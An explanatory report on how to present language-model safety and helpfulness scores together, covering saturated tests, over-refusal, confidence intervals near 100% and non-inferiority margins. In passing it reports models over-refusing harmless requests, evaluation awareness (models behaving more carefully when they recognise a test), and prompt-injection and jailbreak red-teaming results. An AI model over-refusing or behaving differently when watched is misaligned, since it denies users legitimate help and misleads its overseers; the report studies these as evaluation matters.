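# How to report safety and helpfulness together when one of the scores has saturated

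## Safety and helpfulness scores, and how papers report them together

Companies that build large language models usually test a new model for both safety and helpfulness before they release it. A safety test measures how reliably the model withholds help it shouldn't give, such as working instructions for a weapon. A helpfulness test measures how well the model helps with legitimate requests. The companies publish their results in a system card or model card, which accompanies the release. Researchers who propose a new training method run the same kinds of test on models trained with it.

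Papers tend to report the two results in one sentence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra claimed "a Pareto improvement" over the model's predecessor in handling unsafe requests safely and avoiding needless refusals of harmless ones. A Pareto improvement means better on at least one score and worse on none. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that its Claude Opus 5 kept high rates of harmless responses along with some of the lowest rates of needless refusal among recent models. Sometimes one score improves while the other worsens. In June 2026, on cybersecurity tests of Anthropic's coding tool, the company reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

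Developers use different names for these quantities, so this report uses the following terms. The *safety score* is the share of test responses, usually to harmful requests, that the grader judges safe. The *violation rate* is 100% minus the safety score. The *helpfulness score* measures how well the responses serve the user, as either the share of requests answered well or a mean grade. *Over-refusal* is the refusal of a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. Over-refusal lowers helpfulness, but helpfulness can also fall without any refusals if the answers become vague or full of warnings.

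### Why the scores come in pairs

Neither a safety score nor a helpfulness score is very informative alone, because a program can reach the maximum on one through behaviour that ruins the other. A program that refused every request would score 100% on a test made of harmful requests, but it would be useless. Obeying every instruction would produce an excellent score on a test made of ordinary requests, even though the program would also carry out harmful ones.

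Real systems show milder forms of these extremes. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a paper from OpenAI, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) say that too much pressure towards harmlessness produces over-refusal, and too much towards helpfulness lets unsafe detail through. They attribute part of the problem to refusal training, which teaches a model to comply fully with requests classed as safe and decline those classed as unsafe. The model therefore learns to react to the intent that the wording suggests. Yuan and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It fully answered the one in dry engineering language and flatly refused the one in blunter words. Such a model can help a malicious user who writes like an engineer and turn away an innocent user who doesn't.

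Researchers have built tests for over-refusal. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) gave the example of a request to translate the question of how to build a bomb into Spanish. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest*, a catalogue page for one of the best-known tests of this kind, lists 450 prompts, which include harmless requests that sound dangerous and similar requests that are unsafe. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a large audit of model behaviour, measures over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests together across several such tests. Its stated reason is that earlier work often treated each failure in isolation.

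Over-refusal also affects users of deployed models. Anthropic set the safeguards around Claude Fable 5 cautiously when it launched the model in June 2026, and its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned users that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but this figure counts every trigger, justified or not, so it is neither a violation rate nor an over-refusal rate. Two months later, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms but continued to block dual-use work such as virology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

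### A typical experiment

The study by Yuan and colleagues follows the usual stages, starting with the choice of *arms*, the systems or methods that an experiment compares. OpenAI had developed an alternative to refusal training that focuses on the model's answer instead of the user's apparent intent and rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the content policy. To isolate the effect of this method, the researchers trained two versions of one model that were meant to differ only in safety training. They also compared o3 (trained with refusal training) with GPT-5 Thinking (trained with the new method). These two products also differ in architecture, training data and general ability, any of which could also explain a gain from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking. A gain between the matched versions is therefore stronger evidence about the method.

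Yuan and colleagues drew about 9,000 prompts on safety-related subjects from anonymised ChatGPT traffic, and a language model sorted them by apparent intent into benign, malicious and dual-use (requests that could serve either purpose). Each model they tested answered every prompt four times, giving about 36,000 responses per model. Other researchers keep separate sets of harmful and harmless prompts from the start.

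A *judge* grades the responses. The judge may be a person, a simple classifier or, as here, another language model with written instructions. For safety it gave each response a 1 if it found no violation of the policy and a 0 if it found any. For helpfulness it used a scale from 1 to 4:

- 1 for a response of no value, such as a flat refusal
- 2 for general safety advice that does not address the task
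- 3 for a partial answer or concrete alternatives
- 4 for a full and clear answer

The researchers averaged the grades for each model and each kind of intent. They plotted the averages with standard errors, which indicate how much an average would vary from sample to sample.

In the matched comparison, the new method raised safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones. Helpfulness rose a little on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking scored 9 percentage points higher than o3 on safety for dual-use prompts and 10 points higher for malicious ones.

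Two grading rules affect how to read these gains. A flat refusal earns the lowest helpfulness grade even when the request is malicious, so a model that refuses a would-be poisoner and then offers safety advice scores higher than one that only refuses. Someone who thinks the bare refusal is the right reply would not count that part of the gain as an improvement. The researchers also averaged helpfulness over safe responses only, to avoid crediting useful answers that broke the policy. That is sensible, but it means each model's helpfulness average covers a slightly different set of responses, depending on where that model failed.

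To check the automatic judge, 3 to 5 human reviewers compared the responses to each of 2,000 prompts, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the new method's responses safe, against 87% for refusal training. They found the new method's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and refusal training's in 30%, and called the rest ties. They also judged which response better balanced being helpful with avoiding harm, which the automatic judge had not assessed, and again favoured the new method.

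The *protocol* is the set of choices behind a score: the prompts, the settings of the system under test, the number of attempts, the judge and the rule for counting. Changing the protocol can change a score by more than the differences that authors want to report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results for the bare model, which programmers reach with no system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of the user's message), and for the same model on the company's consumer site, where the system prompt includes safety instructions. The safety score was 94.67% for the bare model and 99.53% on the consumer site, while over-refusal rose from 0% to 0.34%. The bare model had the lowest safety score of the five Claude models in the comparison, but on the consumer site its score was within 0.01 percentage points of the highest.

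### How developers present the pair

Anthropic prints two tables, one for harmful and one for benign requests, which cover the same 16 policy areas and seven languages. They list both scores for each model, nearly all with a margin of error. OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini divides the safety score into 13 categories of harm, most of them at 0.99 or 1, but gives a single figure for the share of benign requests that the model answered: 0.84 for o3, 0.81 for o4-mini and 0.86 for the older o1. A footnote explains one of the lower safety scores, o4-mini's 0.93 for extremist propaganda. The model correctly refused 28 of the 30 prompts in that category, so it missed a perfect score by only two responses.

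By September 2026 OpenAI had switched to reporting the two scores in a chart. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots how often each model handles harmful requests safely against how helpful it is on legitimate ones. Each model is a point, and a model that improves on both scores moves towards one corner.

Google publishes only how a model's scores changed from the previous version. In Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), violations fell by 0.4 percentage points on text prompts but rose by 5.4 points in the multilingual test, and unjustified refusals rose by 1.1 points. The company summarized this as similar performance with low unjustified refusals and a slight regression outside English. Because the card gives no starting levels, a reader cannot tell whether unjustified refusals roughly doubled, from 1% to 2.1%, or went from 20% to 21.1%.

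### An invented example

A small example with invented numbers is easier to reason about than published results, which have many details. A baseline system, B, and a new method, A, each respond to 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones.

| Arm | Safe responses to harmful requests | Safety score | Violation rate | Helpful responses to harmless requests | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
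| B (baseline) | 194 of 200 | 97.0% | 3.0% | 168 of 200 | 84.0% |
| A (new method) | 199 of 200 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 156 of 200 | 78.0% |

A's safety score is 2.5 percentage points higher and its helpfulness score is 6 points lower, which amounts to five fewer violations and twelve fewer helpful answers. The table does not show how many of A's 44 unhelpful responses were refusals and how many were poor answers.

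An author who wanted to recommend A could draw several conclusions from these figures, some stronger than others. The most modest is that A is safer, which concerns only one column and rests on the difference between six violations and one. The author might add that A is no less helpful, arguing that a gap of twelve answers in 200 could be chance. But a claim that there is no difference needs its own evidence.

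To say that *A is better overall*, the author has to decide how many helpful answers a prevented violation is worth. Someone who runs a homework assistant and someone who runs a chemistry service could reasonably decide differently. The last conclusion, that *A offers a better trade-off*, needs different evidence. A stern system prompt, for instance, could make B more cautious without any new method, and B would then also commit fewer violations and refuse more harmless requests. A offers a better trade-off only if it gives up less helpfulness for its extra safety than B would. The table can't show this because it has no row for a more cautious B.

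OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini contains an example of this pattern. It reports a test of when these models refuse to call an image generator, with the older GPT-4o as the baseline. The safety score rose from 0.96 with GPT-4o to 0.98 with both newer models, while the share of harmless requests fulfilled fell from 0.86 to 0.55 with o3 and to 0.64 with o4-mini. OpenAI described the models as performing "at parity", which is fair for the safety scores but omits o3's 31-point drop in harmless requests fulfilled.

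### What decides which claims stand

Three difficulties largely determine whether an author can make any of these claims. The safety scores in the example are close to 100%, so even a perfect system could beat B by only 3 points, and a few responses decide the ranking. A test is *saturated* when the best systems all score near the top and are statistically indistinguishable. Stanford AIMS Lab marks XSTest as saturated, and OpenAI built harder prompts from production data because its standard safety tests had become "relatively saturated".

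The example also doesn't specify whether A and B were tested under the same protocol. Published scores often come from different protocols, even within a single company. In its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting it deploys, because most usage happens there, and the capability tests at the highest. Both choices are reasonable, but a reader who combined the two sets of results would be describing a system that no one uses. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones because policies, judges and prompts have changed.

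Finally, many papers merge the two scores into one number, which makes ranking easy but hides the separate scores. Stanford AIMS Lab's page for *OR-Bench*, a test of over-refusal, scores 26 models on 150 harmless but sensitive prompts and 150 toxic ones. A model's score is the share of all 300 prompts it handles correctly, by answering the harmless ones and refusing the toxic ones. Two of the models score exactly 0.5, the same score a system would get by refusing every prompt or by answering every prompt.

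## When a safety or helpfulness score has saturated

People who evaluate language models often call a test saturated when its scores look high. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) also require that the best systems be statistically indistinguishable. They define the top of the test as the highest level that systems reach in practice. That level can be below 100%, because some tests mark correct answers as wrong. Akhtar and colleagues cite SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, where OpenAI found that many of the tasks models often failed had checks that rejected working solutions.

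Saturation is defined for a group of systems, so a single score of 99% isn't enough to show that a test is saturated. If another system reliably scores 99.8%, the test still separates the two.

A test has *stagnated* when the best systems' scores are indistinguishable but well below the ceiling. Five models that all score around 60% may share a weakness, or the test may be too noisy or too faulty to separate them. Better models may later spread the scores out. Stagnation and saturation are often hard to tell apart, since few tests come with a reliable estimate of their noise or their ceiling.

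Reaching human-level performance on a test is different from saturating it. Models can score higher than humans and still differ from one another, and for many tests nobody has measured the human score properly.

A model has *mastered* a task such as handling harmful requests if it reliably deals with the requests people will actually send, including those that no test contains. Saturation is good news if the test represents the task well, and developers aim for a score near 100% on a safety test, but a model can also get that score without having mastered the task.

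### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues turn the statistical half of their definition into a number between 0 and 1. The calculation starts from the standard error of each score. For a score *s* (written as a fraction) on *n* prompts, the textbook formula is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). They replace *n* with a smaller "effective" size, by default its square root, so that 10,000 prompts count as 100:

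SE(*s*) = √( *s*(1 − *s*) / √*n* )

They then take the best score, *s*₁, and the *k*-th best, *s*ₖ (normally the fifth), and divide the gap by the standard error of the difference:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*ₖ) / √( SE(*s*₁)² + SE(*s*ₖ)² )

The index is *S* = exp(−*R*²). It equals 1 when there is no gap and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when *S* is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the five best models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives *R* = 0.30 and *S* = 0.92.

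The invented comparison has two arms, so *k* is 2. A is safe on 99.5% of 200 harmful requests and B on 97.0%. With an effective size of √200, or about 14, the standard errors are 1.9 and 4.5 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference is 4.9 points. The 2.5-point gap is about half that, so *S* is 0.77 and the safety test counts as highly saturated. If the formula uses all 200 requests instead, the standard error of the difference shrinks to 1.3 points, *R* rises to 1.92 and *S* drops to 0.03.

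| Effective number of prompts | *S* for safety (99.5% and 97.0%) | *S* for helpfulness (84.0% and 78.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (the full number) | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 14 (the square root) | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The verdict therefore depends on a modelling choice. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and using the full counts would make the largest look unsaturated almost automatically. The square root is reasonable for comparing benchmarks, but it doesn't estimate the noise in any particular test. Someone who wants to know whether A is safer than B on prompts like these should normally start from the full 200 and reduce that number only if the prompts are so similar that they add little information. Even with all 200, a low index doesn't establish a difference. A's lead of 1.92 standard errors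 falls just short of the conventional threshold of 1.96, and the formula becomes unreliable when scores are this close to 100%.

When Akhtar and colleagues switched from the square root to the full number in their own data, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category. The index is therefore much better for ranking benchmarks than for deciding whether a single benchmark is saturated.

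With the square root, the table's helpfulness scores come out as more saturated than its safety scores, even though the helpfulness scores are far from 100%. This is because the formula doesn't measure closeness to a ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues estimate the ceiling as the best observed score, so the best model is always at it. A high index alone is therefore at most evidence of stagnation. On LiveBench, a general test whose makers update it regularly, *S* was 0.99 with the top models at about 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues read this as stagnation.

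Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applied the index to different types of task. Mathematics tests with a high index all had top scores near 100%. Most writing tests had top scores well below the maximum, yet all but one had a high index. Majumdar explains this by arguing that a writing prompt leaves out much of what determines the preferred answer, such as the reader's taste, and no model can recover information that has no fixed value. On this view some plateaus are permanent, whereas Akhtar and colleagues expect that better models may break them. Scores from a single date can't show which view is right. This matters for helpfulness scores, because judges often grade open-ended answers. If a mean grade stops rising at 3.4 out of 4, readers' tastes may differ too much for it to go higher, or current models may not be good enough yet.

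### What 60 benchmarks show

To find out which benchmarks saturate, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 61 reports that model developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. From the 190 benchmarks used in those reports, they kept text-only ones with clear scoring, repeated use and a current leaderboard, then added others to fill gaps, for a total of 60. A team of 23 researchers annotated the 60 benchmarks, and the analysis covers 14 properties, including age, size, language and whether the test data are public.

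With the default settings, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of these reached 0.9. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. That trend isn't statistically significant by itself, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation in a regression on all the properties together. Popularity, measured by citations, had no significant association with saturation after controlling for age.

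The other consistent predictor was test size, with larger tests less saturated. This is partly because the formula for the standard error includes the number of items, so a larger test gets a lower index than a smaller one even if the models' scores on both are identical. Using more prompts is still good practical advice, since it makes small differences easier to detect.

Akhtar and colleagues found no visible sign that private test sets take longer to saturate than public ones, and rejected the hypothesis that they do. Many people expect them to, because models can't memorise prompts they have never seen. If their sample were the only evidence, I would be more cautious about rejecting the hypothesis, because four private benchmarks are too few to rule out a real benefit.

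 Expert-written benchmarks did show lower saturation than others of similar age. Open-ended questions lasted no longer than multiple-choice ones.

Few of the 60 benchmarks test safety. One that does is AIR-Bench, whose prompts follow risk categories from regulations and company policies. The index also assumes that a score is a simple average over fixed items, and Akhtar and colleagues say that scores from a judge need their own estimate of uncertainty. Their findings are therefore only indirect evidence about the safety and over-refusal tests in system cards.

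### Why a safety score can approach 100%

Suppose two models score 99.5% on a set of harmful requests. If they have mastered the task, their scores should stay high when the developer changes the prompts, the grading and the setting. Several other explanations also fit these scores, but if one of them is correct, the scores should fall under one of these changes.

A score may saturate because the prompts are too easy. This happened when Anthropic tested its models against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 had both saturated the company's automated browser test, with almost no successful attacks. Professional attackers then looked for weaknesses in Opus 4.6 in more complex environments. Without additional safeguards, at least one attack succeeded in 80% of the 148 environments. The same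 attacks worked in 55% of environments against Sonnet 4.6 and in only one against Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered to a limited set of partners in April 2026. The old test had missed both a serious weakness and a large difference between models.

Longer conversations can have a similar effect. On single messages about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic found harmless responses in 99.58% of cases for Mythos Preview, 99.48% for Sonnet 4.6 and 99.41% for Opus 4.6, with differences within the margin of error. In conversations of several turns, Mythos Preview responded appropriately throughout in 94% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 76% and Opus 4.6 in 64%. The graders for long conversations apply different criteria, which could account for some of the drop from 99% but not for the 30-point gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. That gap was statistically significant even with margins of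 error of 7 and 14 points.

A score can also saturate because the grading scale is too coarse. A judge that only marks responses safe or unsafe gives the same mark to an exemplary answer and to one that barely stays within the policy. Yuan and colleagues' four-point helpfulness scale has the same limit at the top, where every full and clear answer gets a 4. Researchers can check for this by asking reviewers to choose between pairs of top-graded responses. If the reviewers consistently prefer one model's answers, the models differ in a way the scale didn't capture. Pass-or-fail grades also leave out how severe each failure is. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the faster GPT-5 model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on requests for exploitative sexual content, but that the researchers who read the offending responses judged them to be of low severity.

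The judge may also miss the failures that remain. If it never flags a certain kind of violation, a model can commit that violation every time and still score 100%. Anthropic's staff observed that Sonnet 4.6 sometimes delayed referring users to crisis services, or used language that validated their reluctance to seek help. Anthropic later split its grader for long conversations about suicide and self-harm into two specialised ones to better account for these problems. More prompts would not have helped. Someone has to read a sample of the responses that the judge passed, or plant known violations among them and count how many it flags.

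Finally, the model may recognise the test and behave more carefully than it would with real users. OpenAI lists this *evaluation awareness* as a limitation of its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra and cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. One check is to compare test results with behaviour in real use. Another is to inhibit the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness and then audit its behaviour, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.6. More failures afterwards would suggest that recognising the test had inflated the score, although the intervention might also damage the model in other ways.

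Training on similar prompts can inflate a score even if the model doesn't recognize the test. To check for this, OpenAI drew its fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, from two attacking models. Half came from a model that had helped generate the training data, and half from one that had not. If GPT-6 Astra resisted only the familiar attacker, its scores on the two halves would differ.

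### How developers handle saturated tests

A developer can replace a saturated test, make a harder version or keep it to detect regressions. OpenAI chose to replace its standard set of disallowed requests because, according to its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the set "no longer provides a useful signal of incremental changes" in safety. ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks, scored 1.000 in six of the set's eight categories and at least 0.988 in the other two. OpenAI said that it would soon stop publishing the set, and introduced its Production Benchmarks, which use long conversations modelled on real use.

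On the new benchmarks, the agent scored between 0.803 and 0.989 depending on the category, and o3 scored between 0.672 and 0.925. OpenAI had described the two as at parity on the old set, but on the new one the agent was ahead in all 11 categories, by as much as 14.5 points. For sexual content involving minors, the agent scored 1.000 on the old set and 0.854 on the new. The harder set could detect both improvements and declines, and a month later OpenAI reported that the faster GPT-5 model was significantly better than GPT-4o on requests for illicit help and significantly worse on threatening hate speech.

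But harder prompts change what the score means. OpenAI built the Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models did not yet handle ideally, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. So a score of 0.854 doesn't mean that one in seven such conversations with real users goes wrong.

Choosing prompts this way can also favor newer models, because an older model will score worse on prompts selected for its failures than on a fresh sample. OpenAI acknowledges this effect in its jailbreak tests, where it expected lower scores from GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. The browser attacks on Opus 4.6 have the same bias, and Anthropic notes that they may miss weaknesses specific to Mythos Preview.

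Anthropic kept its saturated tests, on the grounds that they still reveal clear regressions, and added harder ones. The original test used 6,000 handwritten prompts. For the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic generated 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts in each of 14 policy areas, making the harmful requests less explicit and giving the harmless ones elaborate justifications or an academic framing.

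| Model | Safety score, original test | Safety score, harder test | Over-refusal, original test | Over-refusal, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.64% | 99.18% | 0.68% | 0.04% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.69% | 99.28% | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.70% | 98.62% | 0.26% | 6.01% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.95% | 98.40% | 0.09% | 8.50% |

The safety scores barely changed on the new harmful prompts, and Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better on them. The harmless prompts reversed the order of the models, with Sonnet 4.5 going from refusing least often on the original test to refusing most often on the harder one. Anthropic attributes this to Sonnet 4.5 treating long justifications as possible attempts to establish false legitimacy. In one example, the prompt described a medical student's hospital placement in detail and then asked for common symptoms of chemical exposure.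 Sonnet 4.5 declined, while Opus 4.6 answered. The original test covers seven languages and the harder one only English, but this doesn't explain the reversal, since Sonnet 4.5 also refused less often than Opus 4.6 on the English part of the original.

On the original test, Opus 4.6 is safer than Sonnet 4.5 but refuses more harmless requests, which looks like a trade-off. On the harder test, Opus 4.6 is safer and also refuses fewer harmless requests, so the choice of test changes the joint claim about safety and helpfulness.

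In the same table, Opus 4.5 beat Opus 4.6 by 0.10 points on the harder harmful prompts, but this difference is probably unimportant. Anthropic found it statistically significant because the sample was very large, but saw no meaningful difference in safety when it examined the responses. The saturation index for these two scores is about 0.98 when calculated with the square root of the number of harmful prompts (70,000) and about 0.01 when calculated with the full number.

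Developers also add new subjects to existing tests. By June 2026 Anthropic had updated its long-conversation tests on tracking and surveillance to keep up with new threats. A small addition can change the results a lot. When Anthropic added 12 harder malicious tasks to its test of Claude Code, its coding tool, older models did not consistently refuse the new requests to create ransomware, and their scores fell. Opus 4.6 refused 83.31% of malicious requests on the revised test, compared with 96.72% for Mythos Preview.

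In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic also traced almost all of a gap in safety scores to a new subject. On the standard single-message tests, the safety score was 97.84% for Mythos Preview and 99.27% for Opus 4.6, with over-refusal at 0.06% and 0.71%. The new category was illegal and controlled substances, in which Mythos Preview failed to respond appropriately more than 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%. A reader who saw only the totals might wrongly conclude that the new model had become more permissive across the board. The size of the effect is plausible, since a 20-point gap in one of 16 equally weighted categories would lower the total by 1.25 points, and the observed gap was 1.43. On the harder test, which lacked that category, the safety scores were 99.14% and 99.19%, and over-refusal was 0.02% and 0.04%.

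## What can be claimed statistically about a score near 100%

A safety score close to 100% depends on very few failures. Method A in the invented example failed on one of 200 harmful requests. If it had failed on three of another 200 similar requests, it would have scored 98.5% instead of 99.5%. A *confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range of true scores compatible with the result. If an evaluator repeated the test many times with fresh prompts and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals should contain the true score.

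### Intervals for a single score

The textbook 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for language models, treating the prompts as a random sample from a much larger population of possible prompts. For A the standard error is √(0.995 × 0.005 / 200), or 0.50 percentage points, so the interval runs from 98.5% to 100.5%, which is above the maximum possible score. The upper limit also exceeds 100% in any test of reasonable size that records one, two or three failures. With no failures, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to exactly 100%, even though 200 prompts cannot rule out a small failure rate.

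The interval also misses the true score too often, which is a more serious problem than an impossible upper limit and harder to spot. Suppose a system's true violation rate is 0.5%. It will commit no violations in 37% of tests with 200 prompts, and in those tests the interval will exclude the true rate. The "95%" interval therefore contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

More prompts improve the interval's coverage, but not steadily. For the same true rate of 0.5%, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that coverage climbs to 94.5% at 591 observations and drops to 79.2% at 592. At 592, a test with one violation gives an upper limit just below 0.5%, so the interval misses the true rate after one violation as well as after none.

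Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of models whose true scores they knew. They found that textbook confidence intervals, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples, were too narrow on small tests. Their warning is about tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. For safety scores, the number of failures is a better guide to whether the textbook formula works than the number of prompts. The formula works badly for two violations in 1,000 prompts, but it works well for Anthropic's harder test of 70,000 harmful prompts, which produced more than 500 violations from Claude Opus 4.6.

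For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. The textbook method computes the standard error from the observed score, which is exactly what goes wrong when that score is 100%. The Wilson interval instead considers each possible true score *p*, computes the standard error that *p* would imply, and keeps *p* if the observed score *s* lies within 1.96 of those standard errors:

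|*s* − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* )

| Safe responses | Textbook 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 194 of 200 (B) | 94.6% to 99.4% | 93.6% to 98.6% |
| 199 of 200 (A) | 98.5% to 100.5% | 97.2% to 99.9% |
| 200 of 200 | 100% to 100% | 98.1% to 100% |

For samples above 40, Brown and colleagues prefer a simpler formula that adds two successes and two failures to the counts and then applies the textbook method. For A, this gives an interval of 96.9% to 100.2%, which exceeds 100%, so the Wilson interval is the better choice for a score this close to 100%.

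For a perfect score, the *rule of three* gives a quick approximate upper limit on the violation rate. If the true violation rate is *v*, the probability of seeing no violations in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *v*)ⁿ. The largest *v* that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies (1 − *v*)ⁿ = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, *v* is approximately 3/*n*. After 200 safe responses out of 200, the violation rate could still be about 1.5%. (The Wilson limit in the table is slightly looser because it comes from a two-sided interval.) *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains how drug-safety assessors apply the rule to side effects that no patient in a trial had.

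The rule is useful for interpreting the small categories in system cards. OpenAI's category for extremist propaganda had 30 prompts, so even a perfect score would have been compatible with a violation rate of nearly 10%. A developer needs about 3,000 prompts without a violation to support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%.

All these formulas assume that the prompts are independent. Translating a harmful request into seven languages violates this assumption, because a model that mishandles it in one language will probably mishandle it in others. Miller recommends *clustered* standard errors, which allow for similarity within such groups. On a reading test with many questions per passage, they were three times as large as the ordinary ones. Repeated answers to one prompt also form a cluster. They reduce the noise in that prompt's score but add no new prompts, so 36,000 responses to 9,000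 prompts don't count as 36,000 independent observations.

### Why "no significant loss" is not "no loss"

If the two sets of responses are independent, A's 2.5-point lead in safety is 1.9 standard errors, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to +5.1 points and a p-value of 0.056. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two arms were equally safe. This p-value is unreliable because there were only seven violations across the two arms. Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible outcomes directly and tends to give p-values that are too large, gives 0.12. Both values are above the usual 5% threshold, so this test has not established that A is safer.

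The change in helpfulness is −6 points, with a standard error of 3.9 points and a 95% interval from −13.7 to +1.7. Because the interval contains zero, an author could truthfully write that A showed no statistically significant loss of helpfulness. Many readers would take this to mean that A is as helpful as B, but the test was too small to rule out a loss of 13 points.

A Bayesian calculation of the kind Bowyer and colleagues recommend makes the two results easier to compare. If every true score was equally plausible beforehand, the probability that A is safer than B is about 97%, and the probability that A is less helpful than B is about 94%. Reporting the first as a gain and the second as no change treats nearly equal evidence differently.

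This mistake is common. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles that discussed a non-significant finding, and estimated that between 76% and 85% of such articles treat the finding as showing no effect. Their count includes softer wording such as "the groups were similar". Researchers who compress language models often claim that the smaller model matches the original. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 such claims and found none for which the researchers had declared in advance how large a difference would still count as equivalent.

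Safety papers use similar language. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) compares a new safety-training method with standard fine-tuning and calls full-compliance rates of 48.8% and 49.6% on the harmless prompts of XSTest "comparable". With 250 such prompts, the gap is two responses. If the two sets of results are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference extends almost 9 points on either side of that gap. The observed rates are close, but the true rates could differ substantially in either direction.

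### Superiority, non-inferiority and equivalence

Medical researchers often need to show that a new drug is about as good as an existing one, and they have developed methods for doing so. These methods require a *margin*, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. EMA's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft from the European Medicines Agency, defines three claims by the position of the 95% interval for the difference. With the difference written as A minus B and the margin as *m*:

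- *Superiority*: the whole interval lies above 0.
- *Non-inferiority*: the whole interval lies above −*m*, so A may be worse than B, but by less than the margin.
- *Equivalence*: the whole interval lies between −*m* and +*m*.

A's helpfulness interval extends down to −13.7, so A would count as non-inferior only with a margin wider than 13.7 points. Few people would consider a loss that large unimportant.

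A result can show both non-inferiority and a real loss. If the interval ran from −2 to −0.5 and the margin was 3 points, A would be non-inferior and also significantly worse, and a careful author would report both findings. *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, includes this case among its examples. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares how language models solve the same puzzles in English and Korean, has examples too. Four of its 12 models differed significantly between the languages, but by less than 5 points, well within the study's 10-point margin.

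The FDA distinguishes two limits on the margin. The first is the established drug's entire benefit over a placebo, since a new drug that loses all of it may be useless. The second is the largest clinically acceptable loss, which is usually smaller. In the agency's evaluation of a new heart attack treatment, earlier trials had indicated that the existing drug lowered mortality by at least 2.1 percentage points. Clinicians decided that a new drug must keep at least half of this benefit, so the trial had to rule out an increase in mortality of 1.05 points.

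For language models, the first limit will rarely help much. Suppose a model is safe on 60% of harmful requests before safety training and 98% afterwards. The training added 38 points, but nobody would accept losing 19 of them. EMA likewise says of drugs that a large effect over placebo doesn't make a large loss acceptable.

When scores are near 100%, a margin in percentage points can be more permissive than it sounds. If the baseline is 98% safe, a one-point margin allows violations to rise by half, from 2% to 3%. If the baseline is 99.5% safe, the same margin allows them to triple, from 0.5% to 1.5%. An author can avoid this by stating the margin as a ratio, such as requiring the new violation rate to be less than 1.25 times the old one.

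Choosing how much loss is acceptable (the margin) is a judgement about consequences, so it should not be left to a new method's developers, who benefit from a wide margin. EMA recommends consulting clinical experts or patient representatives. For a model, the equivalent groups are the people who will deploy it and those its failures could harm. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, favours basing the margin on a substantive criterion, such as a service agreement, over picking a round number.

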